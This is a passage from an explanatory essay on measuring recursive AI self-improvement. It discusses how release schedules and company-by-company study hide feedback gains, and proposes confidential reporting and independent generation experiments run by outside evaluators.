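Release schedules can hide feedback even when a laboratory eventually releases its models. Suppose a laboratory completes a cycle every three months and releases every third model. Outsiders would see successive gains of 10%, 12% and 15% as a single improvement of 42%, and could not calculate a feedback ratio from it. If each release comes six months after training ends, the laboratory will have completed two more cycles before outsiders can test the result of the first three.

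Studying one company at a time can also hide feedback, as in the example of the two laboratories. If improvements pass between companies through published research, hiring and shared software, each company's own records will make the feedback look weaker than it is.

### Who has the evidence

AI companies have most of what a proper test would require, including their old models, records of every training run, and staff who could carry out the experiment. Anthropic based much of its June 2026 account of AI speeding up its work on previously unreported internal data. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could use public sources to estimate staff numbers and roughly how computing power is divided, but not much else. Researchers have also given the problem little attention. Chen and colleagues identify measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the least studied part of the field.

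The companies' own figures are hard to verify. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention, while one with strong results has commercial reasons to publicise them. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data using standard methods, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

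METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic came closest to this. For a generation experiment, outside evaluators would need more control. They would have to choose the tasks, keep them secret from the company until the test, and state in advance how they would calculate the feedback ratio. They would also need computing logs and records of human help, to check that no generation received more than its share of either.

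The company would have to keep its older models and the software they ran on in working order, so that evaluators could give old and new models the same job. It would also have to agree beforehand to let the evaluators publish the gains and their margins of error, whatever the results. Competitors would learn something about how fast the company was progressing, but not the training methods that produced the gains. A second team could then repeat the experiment with another company's models.
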